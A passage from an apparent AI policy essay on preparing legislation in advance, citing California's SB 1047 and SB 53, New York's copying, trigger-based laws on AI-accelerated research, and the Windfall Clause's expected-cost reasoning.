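| Work starts after the accident | Month 12 | Month 17 | Month 6 |
| Work finished beforehand | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 6 |

Existing work can be very useful, as it was in California and New York. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but then asked a group of experts for recommendations. They reported in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on both their report and the failed bill. New York later copied much of California's text. To get SB 53 passed, however, legislators weakened it considerably, dropping a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Advocates who prepare a bill should therefore decide beforehand which parts they can give up.

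A prepared proposal could also honestly connect a popular complaint with a safety measure. If job losses create an opportunity to pass AI legislation, a bill that requires employers to report when they replace staff with AI could also require AI developers to report how much of their own research AI does. The second requirement would be useful even if employment recovered.

Legislators could go further and pass a law now that takes effect only when a trigger is met. For example, developers might have to get outside approval for new internal models once an independent assessment finds that AI has doubled the pace of their research. Opponents may accept such a law more easily while the trigger seems remote. The Windfall Clause depends on the same idea. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the clause would have an expected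 cost of only about $650 million in present value, so the company might sign.

That reasoning works less well once a company expects to succeed, which is a reason to seek agreement early. A legislature could still repeal the law before the trigger was met, but opponents would have to win a vote to do it, which is harder than delaying a vote as they can today.
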